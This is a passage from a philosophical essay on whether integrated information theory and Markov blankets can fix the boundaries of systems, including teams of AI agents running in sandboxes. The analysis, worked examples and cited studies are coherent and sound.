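IIT's defenders can better reply that a coarse grain can have memory and still get a score, provided that there is a finest level made of discrete units without memory. Albantakis and colleagues build larger units out of these finest ones and derive the larger units' probabilities from those of the finest. If we gave the lamp's two "off" phases equal weight, for instance, the probability that it comes on next would be 1/2. The objection is therefore decisive against calculating φs directly from recordings of neurons, but less so against the claim that a brain has a φs that nobody can calculate.

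### Continuous quantities

There may be no finest level of discrete units. The voltage across a neuron's membrane varies continuously, and so do the fields of fundamental physics. IIT treats all of a system's states as equally likely before it measures what the current state changes. No probability distribution can make every value in an unlimited range equally likely. Sharp limits on the range would solve the problem, but Barrett and colleagues point out that membrane voltages have none.

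One could divide the range into bins and count each bin as a state. Barrett and colleagues are unsure whether the scores would stay finite as the bins get narrower. The pair of units that swap states shows how the scores might grow without limit. With two states each, the pair has a φs of 2. Applying the same formula to units with m states each gives a φs of 2 log₂ m, which is 4 with four states and 20 with 1,024. If the units swapped a continuous voltage perfectly, every finer division would raise the score, and no grain would have the highest one. Noise helps, because the probability of landing in any particular bin falls as the bins narrow, which eventually lowers φs again.

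McQueen and Tsuchiya say that extending their approach to continuous systems is perhaps its biggest challenge. They mention versions of IIT for quantum networks as a sign of progress, but for hard cases they assume discrete units. For example, they would divide a lake into interacting portions of water. This makes the question easier to think about, but it requires choosing the size of the portions.

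Barrett and colleagues would rather rewrite the theory for continuous fields. The electromagnetic field would then support consciousness, and neurons would provide the structure that lets the field take on complex forms. They also suggest calculating everything from the shape of the present state, without past or future states, which would deal with memory. Either change might move the boundaries, since the candidates would be regions of a field instead of sets of neurons. Barrett and colleagues are agnostic about whether any revision can succeed.

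### Which grain wins?

Even a small discrete system has different scores at different grains. If we observe the swapping pair only at every second step, each unit is always in the same state as when we last saw it. Each unit then seems to depend only on itself, so φs falls from 2 to 0.

A change of variables can do the same. Suppose we record A's state and whether A and B differ. Swapping two states never changes whether they differ, so A has no effect on the second variable. Influence runs only one way, so φs is again 0.

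This looks like the problem with the house, where a Markov blanket disappeared when an engineer recorded a difference in temperature. According to IIT, the right grain is the one with the highest φs. An observer who looks at every second step and describes two separate units has therefore missed the better description, which has a φs of 2.

According to Albantakis and colleagues, one should start the search from the finest units, find groups that are more integrated than anything inside them, and try different ways of summarising each group's state. One should then look for still larger groups, and repeat this until no further change raises φs. Barrett and colleagues reply that nobody has investigated how to carry out such a search over all the grains of space, time and states.

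IIT's answer is right in principle, but it makes the boundary independent of who describes the system only if every grain has a score and one grain scores higher than all the others.

### What a tie does to the count

When overlapping candidates tie for the highest φs, they exclude each other, because Marshall and colleagues hold that neither is definite. Tied candidates that don't overlap, such as two separate swapping pairs, all count.

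The earlier example with four units shows the effect on the number of systems. AB scored 1.2, CD scored 0.7, and the φs of ABCD rose gradually from 1.0 to 1.3, passing 1.2 on the way. The table assumes that A and B each have a little φs on their own. It also applies to the same scores McQueen and Tsuchiya's stricter wording, under which a complex must have a higher φs than every overlapping candidate.

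| φs of ABCD | Complexes in IIT 4.0 | Complexes on the stricter wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | AB and CD | AB |
| 1.20 | CD, A and B | none |
| 1.21 | ABCD | ABCD |

In IIT 4.0 the number of systems goes from two to three to one. Each count is definite, so the tie doesn't make the number of systems vague. Oddly, though, neither AB nor ABCD exists at the tie, even though both are at their strongest so far.

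The tie in this example lasts only an instant, but symmetrical systems can stay tied. Suppose three identical units are connected in a triangle. Each pair scores 1.0, all three together score 0.8, and single units score less. The pairs AB, BC and CA overlap and tie, so all of them are excluded and ABC becomes the complex. If AB's score then rises by only 0.1%, to 1.001, the complex shrinks from ABC to AB.

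The triangle fits badly with IIT's principle of maximal existence. Because the three pairs tie, ABC exists, although each pair overlaps it and scores higher. The tie is a reason not to choose one pair over another, but it doesn't show that a less integrated set should take their place.

### One system, many values

Ties inside a candidate caused more serious trouble in IIT 3.0, where candidates compete on Φ. To calculate Φ, we take each group of units in the system and find the set of units over which its causes are most integrated. *Computing Integrated Information* (Krohn and Ostwald, 2016) gives an example in which three sets tie but have different probabilities, so Φ depends on which one we use.

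As Moon recounts, researchers have proposed opposite ways to break the tie. The developers of IIT 3.0 chose the largest set, because it carries information about more units. Krohn and Ostwald preferred the smallest, because it explains the same thing with fewer causes. In their own example, this rule removes only one of the three sets. They added another criterion to choose between the other two, but accepted that it wouldn't work in general. Tononi wrote in an early footnote that when sets of the same size tie, only one is realised, "although which one is indeterminate".

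*On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* (Hanson and Walker, 2023) presents an algorithm that lists every value of Φ the definition permits for a given system. A system with only an AND gate and an OR gate has 83 such values.

This affects McQueen and Tsuchiya because they use IIT 3.0. If Φ for AB can take many values, it may be higher than Φ for ABCD on some of them and lower on others. With its ties unresolved, Φ has several exact meanings, so it is vague in the same way as "bald", even for small discrete networks. McQueen and Tsuchiya's claim to avoid vagueness completely is therefore too strong for IIT 3.0.

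Moon proposes excluding all the tied sets and taking the next most integrated set that isn't tied with another. If either of two sets of causes would be enough to put a mechanism in its present state, removing one makes no difference, because the other would still produce that state. In IIT, to exist is to make a difference, so Moon infers that neither set exists from the system's own perspective.

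This gives a unique answer, but the argument for it is weak. If two stones hit a window at the same moment and either alone would have broken it, the window would still have broken without one of them. It would not have broken without both, so it would be wrong to conclude that neither stone helped break it.

Most of this doesn't affect the boundary in IIT 4.0, because candidate systems are compared by φs and not by Φ. A system can still have several equally good candidates for its cause or effect state, but Albantakis and colleagues then choose the one that gives the highest φs. If those are tied too, the boundary stays the same because φs is the same for each. They use a similar rule for Φ, choosing the option that makes it largest. IIT 4.0 is therefore the better version to use for answering the composition question with integrated information.

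### Beyond a dozen units

A unique score is of limited use if nobody can calculate it. With 12 units there are 4,095 candidates, and the largest can be divided into groups in over four million ways, before considering which direction of influence to cut. For the 302 neurons of a roundworm, there are about 10⁹¹ candidates. An experimenter would also have to put the system into every possible state to get the probabilities needed for the calculation. Albantakis and colleagues accept that a full analysis is possible only for idealised systems of a few units.

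Researchers therefore use other measures in real brains. The most successful is the perturbational complexity index. An experimenter gives the brain a magnetic pulse and measures how varied the electrical response is. The index is reliably lower when people are in deep sleep or under anaesthesia than when they are awake.

Albantakis and colleagues call such measures crude approximations of Φ, but Barrett and colleagues argue that they are only proxies. Newton's theory of gravity counts as an approximation of Einstein's because we can calculate how far apart their predictions for a rocket will be. A country's gross domestic product is a proxy for its standard of living because no formula connects the two, and none connects the index to Φ either. In simple models, the same change often moves different proxies for Φ in opposite directions.

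A measure has to be more accurate to draw a boundary than to tell sleep from waking. If AB scores 1.2 and ABCD scores 1.0, we can be sure that AB's true value is higher only if the errors in the two scores add up to less than 0.2. With a proxy, we don't know how large the errors are.

### A ring that is provably one system

In October 2026, *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (Mayeux, 2026) proved where the boundary lies for a family of systems of unlimited size. Each system is a ring of N units that are either on or off. At every time step, a unit turns on if an odd number of units are on among itself and its next two neighbours clockwise (the exclusive-or of the three). If N is at least 8 and not divisible by 3, the whole ring is a complex, whatever state it is in. Language models wrote the detailed proofs under Mayeux's direction, and the program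 Lean checked every step of them.

The exclusive-or makes φs easy to work out. If a cut replaces any of a unit's inputs with noise, the unit's next state becomes a coin toss, which costs exactly 1. The loss from a cut is therefore the number of units it damages. IIT 4.0 divides this loss by the number of possible connections the cut removes, and uses the cut with the lowest result. For a ring of eight, Mayeux's general bounds give:

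| Units damaged | Possible connections removed | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.143 |
| 2 | at most 16 | at least 0.125 |
| 3 | at most 26 | at least 0.115 |
| 4 | 36, with the best cut Mayeux considers | 0.111 |

The last cut divides the ring into arcs of three, three and two units. Since it has a lower loss per connection than any cut that damages three units or fewer, the cut that IIT uses must damage at least four. So φs for the whole ring is at least 4. (Mayeux states the theorem as "above 4", but the proof gives "at least 4", which is enough.)

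Every smaller set scores less than 4. If we leave a unit out, the units that used to read it have one fewer connection for a cut to damage. We can then split the remaining units roughly in half and damage only one of them. A set of k units therefore scores at most 4k/(k + 1), which is 3.5 for seven units and always below 4.

Symmetry also doesn't cause a tie for the whole ring, because it is the only set of eight units. When all eight units are on, the eight sets of seven are the same apart from rotation, so they have equal scores. If they had scored highest, they would have excluded one another.

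This result depends on dividing by the number of connections. Without this division, IIT would use the cut with the smallest loss, and the ring of eight would score 1, because cutting off a single unit's inputs damages nothing else. The six units left after removing two opposite ones would also score 1, so they would tie with the ring and neither would be a complex.

Albantakis and colleagues include a division in their formula so that the weakest point of a system doesn't depend on the number and size of the pieces. This aim is sensible, but another formula might achieve it too. Barrett and Mediano argue that Φ can be identical to the level of consciousness only if no other formula fits IIT's axioms. Albantakis and colleagues show that their way of comparing probabilities is the only one with three properties they want. This is a step towards uniqueness, but it covers only one part of the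 φs calculation.

The theorem also covers only a ring that makes up the entire universe of Mayeux's model, so no larger candidate competes with it. If the ring were part of a bigger network, the ring together with some of its neighbours might score higher and exclude it. Mayeux also compares only sets of the original units, whereas IIT in principle requires a comparison with coarser grains. The result is still the first proof that systems of growing size satisfy the exclusion postulate. Before it, researchers had only calculated individual examples.

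### Vague, undefined or out of reach

A boundary rule can fail to give an answer because it is vague, it is undefined for the case, or nobody can carry out the calculation. Only vagueness produces the borderline cases that Lewis and Sider's argument depends on. The rule "close enough together" has such cases, and so does Φ in IIT 3.0 if nothing determines which of its rival values is correct. For discrete networks without memory, φs in IIT 4.0 has no borderline cases, even when candidates tie.

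Where φs is undefined, the rule gives no verdict, so there are no borderline cases. For now this is a gap in a theory that is still being revised, but a permanent gap would be as bad as vagueness. If φs is the whole truth about composition and a lake has no φs, then nothing settles whether the lake exists, and there is no definite number of things that exist. A defender of the rule has to hold that today's formula is an incomplete version of one that covers lakes.

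The maximum can be well defined even when nobody can calculate φs. A ring of 1,000 units has about 10³⁰¹ candidates, too many for any computer to check, but Mayeux's proof shows that exactly one of them is a complex.

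## Where would Markov blankets put the boundary of an AI collective?

Markov blankets fit software agents better than they fit cells. Neighbouring cells can affect each other through heat, pressure and many chemicals, while agents on separate computers affect each other almost entirely through the messages and files that the software passes between them. A complete record of that traffic can be an exact blanket. The problem is that every possible group of agents then has a blanket too.

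### The record of messages

We can split the coordinator and the three workers surveying research on a drug into two sides, for example with the coordinator and worker 1 on side A and workers 2 and 3 on side B. Let x be everything private to side A, which is whatever its agents have read on their own, plus their random seeds. (A language model usually picks each word at random from several likely ones, and the seed is a number that fixes those picks.) Let y be the same for side B, and assume for now that x and y are independent. Let m be the ordered record of every message and file write that crosses from one side to the other.

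Each entry in the record depends only on the sender's private variables and on earlier entries. So for any record m we can define a function a(x), which is 1 if side A with private variables x would have sent its share of m in reply to side B's share, and 0 if not. The function b(y) does the same for side B. The probability of the whole situation is then

p(x, y, m) = [p(x) a(x)] × [p(y) b(y)]

The first bracket contains only x and the second only y. If we fix m and divide by its probability, the two stay separate:

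p(x, y | m) = p(x | m) p(y | m)

This is the blanket condition, with the record as the blanket. The record doesn't need to include messages within a side, because x and m already determine those messages and everything side A's agents will have in memory at the end.

To see why it works, suppose that workers 1 and 2 have each found between 0 and 3 trials, and that all 16 combinations are equally likely. Worker 1 writes that it has at least 2, and worker 2 replies that it has at most 1. That leaves four combinations, in which worker 1 has 2 or 3 and worker 2 has 0 or 1. Learning one worker's number still doesn't help us guess the other's, because each message narrows the sender's possibilities without linking them to the receiver's.

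Cryptographers use the same result. Tyagi and Watanabe (2014), in *Converses for Secret Key Agreement and Secure Computing*, study parties who try to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper reads every message. As in the team, each message depends on what the sender has observed, the sender's own random numbers and the messages so far. *Secret Key Capacity For Multipleaccess Channel With Public Feedback* (2019) states the rule in words: independent observations remain independent given the whole exchange. If they didn't, the parties would have something in common that the eavesdropper lacked, and could try to make a key from it. (Encryption on the internet gets around this by relying on calculations that are too slow to reverse, not on missing information.)

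### Fourteen blankets

The derivation works however the agents are divided into two sides, so every non-empty proper subset of the team has a blanket separating it from the rest. A team of four agents has 14 such subsets (four single agents, six pairs and four groups of three), and a team of n agents has 2ⁿ − 2. The 14 subsets come from only seven divisions, because each division has two sides and the condition allows either to count as the inside.

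The whole team isn't among the 14 subsets because it leaves no agent outside. If we count the user as a fifth party, there are 30 subsets. These include the whole team, but also the user paired with worker 2.

So the blanket rule has no borderline cases here, but it also accepts every proposed boundary. The causal blankets of Rosas and colleagues had the same drawback, since every split of the world has a causal blanket. The difficulty for chemical spots was deciding how much leakage to allow, but the rule still doesn't single out a boundary for software agents, which need not leak at all.

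### Three ways to lose the blanket

The derivation used the full record and assumed independent private variables. Relaxing either can remove the blanket.

Suppose first that we look only at the current version of the shared file. Worker 1 wrote its number of trials there, and worker 2 then replaced it with the total for both, which is 3. If we know only the total, each worker's number determines the other's. Knowing the total therefore raises the dependence between the two numbers from zero to 2 bits, the maximum for two four-valued numbers. Like the wet pavement, the total is a common effect of two independent causes. The file's edit history restores the blanket because it also contains worker 1's original number.

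In *Embracing sensorimotor history*, Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argue that we rarely have reason to expect the present state of the senses and actions to form a blanket by itself, but that the whole history of senses and actions does form one under mild assumptions. The history version is therefore better for agents with memory, but it is also the version that accepts all 14 subsets.

The private variables may also share a hidden source. In this team they almost certainly do, because the workers are reading about the same drug. Suppose the drug has an even chance of working, and a trial comes out favourable 80% of the time if it works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. If worker 1 reads a favourable trial, the probability that worker 2's trial is also favourable rises from 50% to 68%, and it stays there as long as the messages reveal nothing about the results. We can restore the blanket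 by adding "whether the drug works" to the record, but then the boundary around a worker includes a fact about pharmacology.

A shared seed has a similar effect, but the effect is limited. *One-Shot Variable-Length Secret Key Agreement Approaching Mutual Information* (2018) uses a theorem that two parties can't be more dependent, given the full exchange, than they were at the start. If two workers share only a hidden 64-bit seed, at most 64 bits of dependence can remain.

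Suppose that only workers 1 and 2 share a hidden seed. Then 8 of the 14 subsets, those that contain one of these workers without the other, can lose their blankets. The rule now rejects some subsets, but for a bad reason. It treats workers 1 and 2 as inseparable even if they never exchange a message, while the coordinator and worker 3 remain separable even after exchanging a thousand.

The third way to lose the blanket is to treat the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as unknown. All four agents have the same weights. If we take these as given, they can't make one agent informative about another. But suppose an observer isn't sure whether the team is running a cautious or a generous version of the model. If the observer learns that worker 1 privately rated a weak trial as convincing, they should expect worker 2 to be generous too.

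Biologists face the same choice with genes. In simulations like the one with 16 cells, every cell has the same built-in expectations, which *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* (2020) calls a metaphor for a shared genetic code. Someone who knows that code can treat it as fixed. For someone who doesn't know it, observing one cell provides evidence about all the others.

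If we treat the weights as unknown, no division inside the team would have a blanket, while the team as a whole could still have one separating it from the user. But every other copy of the model has the same weights, so this rule would also join our four agents to a copy that is helping a stranger with a tax return.

Each of these is a choice about how to describe the agents, like the heating engineers' choice of what to record. The agents do the same things whether we keep the file's history or only its latest version, and whether we treat the weights as known or unknown.

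### Directed boundaries

The AI researcher Andrew Critch has proposed a definition of boundaries based on how much leaks across them in each direction. The inward leak is how much the outside helps to predict a system's next internal state and action, once we know its present internal state, actions and perceptions. The outward leak is defined the same way with the two sides swapped. Critch averages or otherwise combines each leak over time, and for a real system he requires only that both be small rather than zero.

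The directed version handles the survey team better than an ordinary blanket does. An agent's memory, seed and copy of the weights can count as part of its internal state, so they no longer produce a leak. A worker's next action depends on that state and the messages it receives. But the same is true of any two workers, or any three agents, considered together. Both leaks are zero for all 14 subsets, so the directed version is more robust but no more selective.

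*Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, a post by Abram Demski on an AI alignment research forum, raises a different objection to boundaries of this kind, which Demski credits to Sam Eisenstat. The post treats a blanket as a fixed set of nodes in a model of the world. An agent that stands still or moves along a predictable path could have one. But if an agent turns left when it hears a noise and right when it doesn't, no fixed set of places and times contains all of the agent and nothing else. We could use nodes that follow the agent, but we would need to have identified the agent first.

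A commenter replied that Demski had defined Markov blankets too narrowly. Any variable that makes two parts of the world independent can be a blanket, even if it isn't a set of nodes in the original model. "The temperature of the skin" is a valid variable wherever the skin is. Demski came to agree, and added a note that the argument had wrongly assumed a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, which records an earlier conversation, reports that three other alignment researchers had also disagreed with Demski's objection.

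The reply is right about the definition, but both sides acknowledged that it leaves a gap. Critch wants a boundary with inputs and outputs, and an arbitrary variable may have no clear place in the causal order. The commenter agreed that the simplest version of the idea doesn't fully specify where the agent is.

For AI teams, the software fills that gap. A message addressed to worker 2 reaches it whichever computer it is running on. A list of current members records who is in the team, even if the coordinator starts a fourth worker only when the first search turns up many trials. The names and the list track the agents, as Demski required, because a programmer has already decided what counts as an agent and who belongs to the team.

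### Does the group have a model of its own?

Since blankets alone don't determine which group is the team, we might add a condition, such as one from active inference, which applies the free energy principle to perception and action. An active inference agent has a generative model, a description of how hidden states of its surroundings produce what it observes, and it acts to bring about the observations it prefers. Perhaps a group is a further thing only if the group itself behaves as though it had such a model.

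Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025), in *As One and Many*, built a group to test how its model relates to its members' models. The group chose repeatedly among three slot machines, one of which gave the preferred outcome 80% of the time and the other two 20%. A "sensory" agent passed each outcome on to 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal agents, who each voted for a machine. An "active" agent then made the group's choice. The voters knew the odds from the start.

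Waade and colleagues recorded only what the group observed and chose, then fitted these data with the same kind of model that each voter had. They estimated one number, the precision, which measures how reliably an agent picks the option it considers best. In the first, second and fourth experiments, the active agent chose each machine with a probability equal to that machine's share of the votes.

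| Experiment | Estimated precision of the group |
|---|---|
| Identical voters | the same as each voter's |
| Voters with different precision | rises with their average, but more slowly |
| The machine with most votes always wins | much higher, especially in large groups |
| Voters with conflicting preferences | much lower |

The first result follows from the voting rule. Choosing in proportion to the votes is the same as picking one voter at random and following its vote, so the group behaves just like a single voter. With majority voting, by contrast, errors tend to cancel. If there are two options and three independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time.

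This shows that a group can have a model that differs from its members' models, and that the way it combines votes affects the result. It doesn't show which groups count as things, because Waade and colleagues placed the agents in a blanket by hand, and their method needs clearly defined group observations and actions before it can start. They also point out that a group need not have a suitable model of its surroundings.

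If we fitted a model to every subset of the survey team and kept the best fit, we would favor subsets with predictable behavior. A worker that replies "done" to every message is easier to model than a team that writes surveys. In the experiment with identical voters, the fitted precision also gives no reason to prefer the group to one of its members.

Group-level inference can also be hard to preserve. *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (2022) studied agents whose joint behaviour matches a spin glass, a physical model of many two-valued units that influence one another to agree or disagree. When the agents are designed in one specific way, their joint behaviour is mathematically equivalent to a known method of statistical inference. The equivalence is "very fragile": simple changes to the agents' models or interactions break it. If having a group-level model made a team a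 thing in addition to its members, a small change to one agent's instructions might end the team's existence, even if its work went on much as before.

### Replacing the workers

A second possible condition is that the group survives the loss of its members. Pezzulo and Levin describe a structure in newts that stays the same when the number of its cells changes. A cross-section of a newt's kidney tubule normally contains eight to ten cells arranged around a central channel. If experimenters make the cells larger, fewer of them form the same tubule, and if the cells are very large, a single one bends around to form the channel by itself.

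The survey team can do something similar. If worker 2 crashes, the coordinator can start a fresh copy, which reads the shared file and carries on. Two workers without a coordinator can't do this, so the condition excludes some groups. But if the coordinator can restart any worker, every group that includes the coordinator can rebuild the team and finish the survey. Counting single agents and the whole team, 8 of the 15 possible groups therefore meet the condition, including the coordinator alone.

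It also matters whether the group replaces its own members. The newt's cells adjust to one another without outside help. If a separate program detects crashes and restarts the agents, no group of agents passes the test unless we count that program as a member.

### Control over the interface

A third proposal is that a group's boundary must be the place where it receives its inputs. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) study agents that exist inside a simulated world, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Any finite patch therefore has a boundary, which consists of the surrounding cells we need to know to predict the patch one step ahead. To predict it two steps ahead, we need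 a wider ring.

On their account, a patch counts as an agent interacting with an environment if it runs a program whose input cells are exactly its boundary. The program reads those cells, updates its internal state and writes an output. This condition excludes most patches of the grid and is better than requiring only a boundary.

It does little to locate the survey team's boundary, though, because we can treat any two workers as one larger program. Its inputs are the messages either worker receives from elsewhere, and its outputs are the messages they send elsewhere. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* combines agents similarly, counting everything that faces inwards as part of the collective's internal state. Neither construction rules out combining the wrong agents.

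We could also require the group to decide for itself what gets in and out. A person can close her eyes, and a cell can open and close channels in its membrane. An AI team could meet this requirement if its members chose which messages to accept, but the people who deploy it often make that decision.

### A thousand agents and one theorem

A team of agents that Anthropic ran in 2026 shows how closely a real system matches the example. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng, Najt and colleagues, 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. All 1,000 agents ran an early version of the same model. The lead divided up the work, and the agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work. They stored their proofs in a shared repository.

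Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer without internet access. Its only connection to the outside was a gateway that passed requests to the model, the repository and the database. This is close to the arrangement in the derivation. No two agents could secretly read the same web page, and the list of 60 statements to prove was common knowledge, so we can treat it as a constant. If the agents' random choices were independent, a full log of the traffic would be a blanket for any division of the team. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 2 possible subsets, or about 10³⁰¹.

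The match isn't perfect, because all the agents relied on the same service to run the model, and a slowdown there could have affected many of them at once without appearing in any message. The log would also have to include every change to the database, since a table that shows only the latest entries has the same problem as the file with the total.

The agents were much less isolated from each other in an earlier arrangement. When Anthropic ran teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. One agent could therefore disrupt another without sending it anything. The engineers moved each agent to its own virtual machine so that the team could grow, which also stopped this interference and made the agents easier to separate statistically.

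The team had little control over its interface. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and the surrounding software sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining. The clearest boundary around the 1,000 agents was the gateway, which Anthropic built before they started.

Blankets also don't reflect how well agents work together. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, and struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers. Well-defined inputs and outputs also make it easy to draw a blanket around each agent separately. In Anthropic's first attempts to prove the theorem with a smaller team, the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively until they moved to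 a platform that recorded which pieces still needed a proof. With the same independent seeds and a full log, the failing team's blankets would have been as exact as the successful team's.

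## Where would maximal integration put the boundary of an AI collective?

Messages and files were enough to give every group of agents a Markov blanket, but IIT applies to physical hardware, not to messages or the program the hardware runs. So to find the boundary of the team surveying research on a drug, we have to look at the computers that run the coordinator and its workers.

Tononi and Koch point out that simulating a giant star doesn't bend space-time around the computer. They think simulating a brain likewise wouldn't give the computer the brain's causal powers. To find the computer's own causal powers, we would have to analyse its physical components, such as its transistors. They suspect these form many tiny complexes and no large one, because each component of a digital circuit exchanges signals with only a few others. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) adds that this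 holds whatever software the computer runs.

IIT applies to the circuits that run a language model, not to the program, so a diagram of the model's layers can't settle the question. In the diagram, signals pass through the layers in one direction each time the model produces a word, and a system without feedback has no integrated information. But the circuits use the same components for layer after layer, so they may have feedback that the diagram doesn't show.

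### Four units and the computer that simulates them

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, tested the idea on a computer small enough to analyse. They started with a target system of four two-valued units, P, Q, R and S, and designed a simple computer of 117 units to simulate it. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, describe how the computer works out each step:

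1. Four data registers hold the simulated states of P, Q, R and S.
2. Other registers hold a program that specifies which state comes next.
3. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among its inputs, combines the present state with the program to get the next state.
4. Buffer units hold the result until a clock lets the data registers update.

The computer needs eight updates for each step of the target. Apart from this difference in speed, both go through the same sequence of states for as long as they run.

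The four target units form a single complex, with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a φs of 0 and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. Findlay and colleagues also tried a target that followed a simple updating rule called Rule 110. Its causal structure was very different from the first target's, but the computer's complexes remained small and simple.

A clock alone can reduce a whole machine's φs to 0 if it controls when the registers update and nothing else in the machine affects it, as the receptors did for the bacterium.

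If we view the computer at a coarser grain, recording only the four data registers at every eighth update, we see exactly the states of P, Q, R and S. But Marshall and colleagues report that coarser grains don't reproduce the target's causal structure either, partly because so much of the computer's activity has to pass through bottlenecks. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) includes a condition that helps explain this. In IIT, a background component can carry influence for only one unit of a complex, but the multiplexer handles the states of all four simulated units.

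The same thing can happen in much smaller systems. Albantakis and colleagues describe three systems of three units each that respond identically to every input and go through equivalent internal states. In one of them, unit A affects B and C but neither affects A, so the whole has a φs of 0 and splits into two complexes. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) explains that components can generally interact in very different ways and still produce the same overall behaviour. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a system with no feedback can reproduce any input-output function. We therefore can't tell how many complexes there are by watching the survey team work.

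The graphics processors that run language models are far larger than the 117-unit computer, with tens of billions of transistors, and they carry out many operations in parallel. Like that computer, they run stored programs and keep time with clocks, so they may well break up in the same way, but nobody has calculated this.

### Is hardware the right level?

Kanai and Ma (2026) argue in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* that a simulation could be conscious. They agree that matching behaviour isn't enough, since a large enough lookup table could do that. They would also compare what happens inside each system when we intervene on its parts. If consciousness depends on that internal organisation, a simulation that really has the same organisation is conscious too.

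They object that fixing the units at the level of hardware is a choice made from outside the system, and that more than one grain might count. The first objection is weak against IIT, which has a rule for choosing the grain, even if nobody can apply it to a real computer. The second is harder to answer because it is an objection to the exclusion postulate itself. If both the circuits and the simulation can count, Findlay's computer might contain both 24 small systems and a simulated system of four units.

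This would allow agents to count as systems, but it wouldn't tell us where each one ends. Kanai and Ma require a simulation to preserve the boundary between the agent, its body and the world, so we need to know where that boundary is before we can check whether the simulation preserves it.

### Looking for an agent in a data centre

Unlike a person, who has their own brain, an AI agent usually has no hardware of its own. Providers typically load a copy of the model onto a group of chips and use it for many conversations at once. The circuits that produce worker 1's next word may also process another user's request in the same fraction of a second. Worker 1's next request may go to another machine, and while the worker waits for a search to finish, it may exist only as stored text.

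Any small complexes in those circuits correspond no more to worker 1 than to the tax return. Under IIT, then, neither the single agent nor the team is a unified system. The theory therefore can't be used to show that the four agents are separate systems that failed to merge into one.

Giving each agent its own conventional computer wouldn't help, since the computer would still break up. A different kind of hardware might. Neuromorphic chips imitate nervous systems, with many simple units that work in parallel and signal to one another directly. Marshall and colleagues limit their conclusion to conventional designs and leave open whether neuromorphic ones could support large complexes. The verdicts in this table are guesses based on their results:

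| Hardware | Likely complexes |
|---|---|
| Conventional servers shared with other users | many tiny ones, none matching an agent |
| One conventional computer per agent | many tiny ones in each computer |
| One highly integrated neuromorphic machine per agent | perhaps one large one per agent |
| One highly integrated neuromorphic machine for the whole team | perhaps one large one for all four |

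The user could receive the same survey in all four cases. Even the last two verdicts are optimistic, because a neuromorphic machine's complex might not match an agent either. Marshall and colleagues consider it possible that such a machine would have a rich causal structure unrelated to the system it simulates.

Complexes also needn't start and stop when agents do. Under IIT, they depend on what components could do as well as on what they are doing, and the theory's proponents predict that silent neurons still contribute to consciousness if they are able to fire. An idle server can therefore contain complexes before the user asks for the survey and after the team has delivered it. Starting a fourth worker on the same server adds no hardware. It can change the circuits' states, which might shift some complexes, but there is no reason to expect exactly one more.

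IIT's proponents allow bodies and tables a weaker kind of existence. *Only what exists can cause* suggests that a human body has more integrated information than most of its parts, most larger collections that include it, and most odd combinations such as someone's ears and shoes. This makes the body a relative maximum. Groups and societies are probably relative maxima too.

The weaker category, which might seem to fit a team of agents, doesn't give a sharp boundary. It requires a system to be more integrated than "most" alternatives, which is vague, and relative maxima can nest, as organs do in bodies. The 117-unit computer doesn't meet even this requirement, because its φs is 0, lower than that of its own fragments.

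### Treating each person or agent as one unit

We could ignore the hardware and treat each agent as a single unit, with messages as the connections. This departs from IIT's rules, which require a larger unit to be more integrated than any of its parts, and a computer with a φs of 0 doesn't meet that requirement. But we might still learn something about how closely the agents work together.

*Integrated information as a metric for group interaction* (Engel and Malone, 2018) applies this measure to data from 68 groups of four people, who had done tasks such as thinking of uses for a brick and solving puzzles from an intelligence test. Some groups talked face to face, while others could only use text chat. A group's state at each moment was the set of members who were speaking or typing.

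Their measure, phi, starts with how much information the group's earlier state gives about its present one. It then divides the group into the two parts that are most independent of each other and subtracts the information each part's earlier state gives about that part's present state. Groups with higher phi tended to have higher collective intelligence, a score based on their performance across all the tasks. The correlation was 0.37, so phi accounted for about 14% of the variation. In a separate study, groups of Wikipedia editors with higher phi produced better articles.

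This makes phi a promising measure of collaboration, but it isn't the quantity that defines a complex. IIT requires us to put a system into every possible state, while Engel and Malone had only records of what people did. For example, suppose the two units that swap states start with A at 1 and B at 0, so the record alternates between 10 and 01. The pair's last state carries 1 bit of information about its next state. But A's last state also carries 1 bit about A's next state, and likewise for B, so the formula gives 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. The IIT 2.0 calculation, which considers all four possible starting states, gave the same pair a score of 2.

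Finding the weakest division would have taken too long for larger groups, so Engel and Malone simplified the measure further by treating every member as a separate part. Suppose we apply this version to two unconnected swapping pairs whose 16 joint states are equally common. The four units together carry 4 bits about their next state, and each alone carries none about its own, so phi is 4. Dividing the set between the pairs would give 0. The simplified measure correlated well with the full one for articles with up to 14 editors (0.83), so it may be good enough for comparing groups, but we can't use it to determine whether a group is really two groups.

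They also measured traffic between computers on the internet and found that phi rose over six years. They took samples of 100 machines, but in 67% of cases the calculation at first failed or gave an impossible value. They then removed the 5% of machines whose activity varied least and tried again, repeating this until the calculation worked. This is a sensible repair for a statistical measure, but it made the membership of a sample depend partly on what the software could handle.

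### Ten agents guess a number

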